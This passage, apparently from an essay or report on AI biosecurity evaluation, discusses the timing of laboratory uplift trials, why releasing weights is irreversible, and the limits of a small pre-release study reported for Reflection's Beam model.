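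Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a model runs only on the company's own servers and a later trial finds dangerous uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards, but people could misuse the model in the meantime. With trials every six months, a new model would wait three months on average for the next one to start, and the laboratory work would take another two. If publication then took six months, as it did for the Active Site paper, the result would arrive about 11 months after the model's release. Righetti therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

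A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, which let anyone run and modify it, so the definitive study would have to come first. The developer could keep the model on its own servers until the next trial is complete and publish the weights only if the result is reassuring.

A small study of written plans is a poor substitute for a laboratory trial. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection tested whether Beam gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant results, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. A study that small can't rule out a large effect. Reflection used the study as one part of its risk assessment, and the company's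 laboratory trials for more capable models are still at an early stage.
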